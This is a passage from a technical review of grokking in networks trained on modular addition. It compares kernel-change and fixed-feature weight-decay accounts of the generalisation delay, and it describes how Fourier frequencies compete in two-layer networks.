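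The reduction to one mode also assumes that γ is constant and positive, though neither homogeneity nor symmetry guarantees even its sign. It ignores interactions between Fourier directions, but omitting pairs from the training set couples them. Pracher and colleagues limited this coupling by choosing the training pairs by the difference a − b, so that adding the same number to a and b leaves the training set unchanged. Products e_k(a) e_l(b) with different values of k + l then cannot mix under a shift-symmetric kernel, but each matched product can still mix with unmatched products that have the same k + l.

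Direct measurements show that the kernel changes as expected. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, Pracher and colleagues averaged the kernel over examples with the same answer and removed changes in overall scale. Between steps 3,000 and 20,000, the averaged kernel became more periodic and its leading eigenvectors turned into standing waves, mostly after training accuracy had levelled off.

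### Grokking with fixed features

A delay proportional to 1/(ημ) can occur with a fixed kernel. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that linear regression with fixed features and weight decay can grok. When a model has more parameters than training examples, some directions in parameter space have no effect on the training outputs. Random starting weights have a component in those directions. The training loss has no gradient there, so the component shrinks only through weight decay, which multiplies it by 1 − ημ at each step. Until it has shrunk, it adds a random function to the model's outputs on new inputs.

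In one of their examples, a model with 1,000 features learns from 100 examples with η = 1 and μ = 0.0001. Their formulas imply that the training error falls below 0.01 within roughly 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above 0.01 for about 12,000. The test error falls smoothly, but the share of test predictions within a fixed tolerance shows the familiar plateau and rise.

In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) solved the linear case with momentum β and found that the delay is proportional to (1 − β)/(ημ). Kim also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 17. The network fitted its 158 training pairs after about 400 steps and reached 90% test accuracy after about 10,500. In a sweep over 27 combinations of η, μ and β, the delay in the runs that generalised grew as (1 − β)/(ημ) to the power 1.01, close to the predicted power of 1. All the runs used the same architecture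 and random seed.

The timing therefore can't distinguish the two accounts, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge. The function the network has learned by the end of training is more informative. In the fixed-feature account, weight decay removes the random starting function and leaves the smallest-weight fit to the training data. That fit generalises well for many tasks, but for modular addition with one-hot inputs and the starting kernel, it is the fit that ranked 14 last for 9 + 5. So features fixed at initialisation can explain a delay but not the high final accuracy.

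This is compatible with a mixed account, in which the features change first and the slow decay of a leftover random function then sets the delay. Kim's measurements suggest that at least part of the feature learning comes later. At step 2,000, after the network had fitted the training data but before it generalised, Kim identified the parameter directions that affected held-out outputs but not training outputs. The weights' component in these directions then shrank several times more slowly than predicted for fixed features, which Kim attributes to continued feature learning. However, the test loss approached its final value at a rate within 25% of the fixed-feature prediction.

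Pracher and colleagues tried to change the kernel directly. They trained 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97, giving both members of each pair the same data and starting weights. For the first 3,000 steps, one member had an extra penalty that pulled its averaged kernel towards that of an already trained network. Both then trained on the same loss. The networks with the early penalty reached 50% held-out accuracy after 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. This is the best evidence so far that the kernel's pattern affects the delay, but it is not conclusive, because the penalty moved the weights and may also have shrunk the random component in the fixed-feature account.

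Two further experiments would help to separate the accounts:

- Repeat Fort and colleagues' test on this task, linearising the network at several points after it has fitted the training data and training each copy with the same weight decay. If a copy generalises as well as the real network and at the same time, its features were already good enough and only the random component had to decay. If it never generalises, the kernel still had to change.
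- Multiply the component in Kim's slow directions by ten. In a linear model this leaves the training outputs unchanged and lengthens the delay by ln 10 · (1 − β)/(ημ) steps, which Kim confirmed in simulation. With the settings of Kim's modular-addition network, the shift would be about 3,800 steps.

Changing the features may matter more than using a neural network. Pracher and colleagues cite work by Mallinar and colleagues (2025) on recursive feature machines, kernel methods that repeatedly adjust their kernel. These machines also grok modular arithmetic, and their features develop a block-circulant pattern after the training loss reaches zero.

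### How frequencies compete

Trained networks usually solve modular addition with a limited set of frequencies, and each hidden unit specialises in one. A kernel that gives all matched products the same rate can't explain this choice of frequencies. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derived the choice from the training data, for two-layer networks with small starting weights and cross-entropy loss.

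In such a network the leading terms of the gradient depend on simple statistics of the data, such as how often each b and c occur together for a given a. If the training set contains every pair, these statistics form matrices that shift a list of numbers round the clock, and Fourier waves are the eigenvectors of every such matrix. Let u, v and w be the amplitudes at frequency k of one hidden unit's weights from a, from b and to the outputs. With a star for the complex conjugate and a constant C,

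du/dt = C w v\* − μu

dv/dt = C w u\* − μv

dw/dt = C u v − μw

No other frequency appears in these equations, so the frequencies evolve independently even though the network is far from its kernel regime. As in the multi-layer linear networks, each factor's growth depends on the size of the others. The target also separates by frequency, since a Fourier transform over a, b and c turns it into a table that is nonzero only where all three frequencies match. Yarotsky and colleagues studied sums of products that learn a table of this form.

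To see the competition, suppose that the three amplitudes are equal and positive, with common value x. Then

dx/dt = Cx² − μx

Without weight decay, the solution is x(0)/(1 − C x(0) t), which becomes infinite at time 1/(C x(0)). With C = 1, a frequency that starts at 1.2 reaches 30 by time 0.8, while one that starts at 1 reaches only 5, so a 20% lead grows to a factor of six. The approximation fails before any amplitude becomes infinite, but by then one frequency dominates the unit. Wang and colleagues also prove that as the dominant frequency grows, the phase of w approaches the sum of the phases of u and v.

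With weight decay, the amplitude x grows only if it starts above μ/C, so units that start below this threshold at every frequency shrink towards zero. Wang and colleagues saw this in networks trained on 80% of all pairs, with random labels on a tenth of the training set. Most units shrank, and the few that grew had nearly all their weight in one frequency.

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Test pairs |
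|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fitted | Fitted | 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | Almost all fitted | Almost all fitted | Almost 100% correct |
| 0.0005 | Fitted | Not fitted | Generalises well |
| 0.001 | Training does not converge | Training does not converge | – |

The starting kernel would produce the 0% in the first row, but that score is weak evidence that the kernel explains the result, since random guessing would score only 1/p.

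Wang and colleagues credit He and colleagues (2026) with an earlier account of the competition and the phase alignment. That account assumed Fourier waves from the outset instead of deriving them from the data. In Wang and colleagues' account, the independence of the frequencies and the threshold both require small weights. A network that starts with large weights can first memorise its training pairs with a nearly fixed kernel, and these equations do not describe how it then reaches a Fourier solution.
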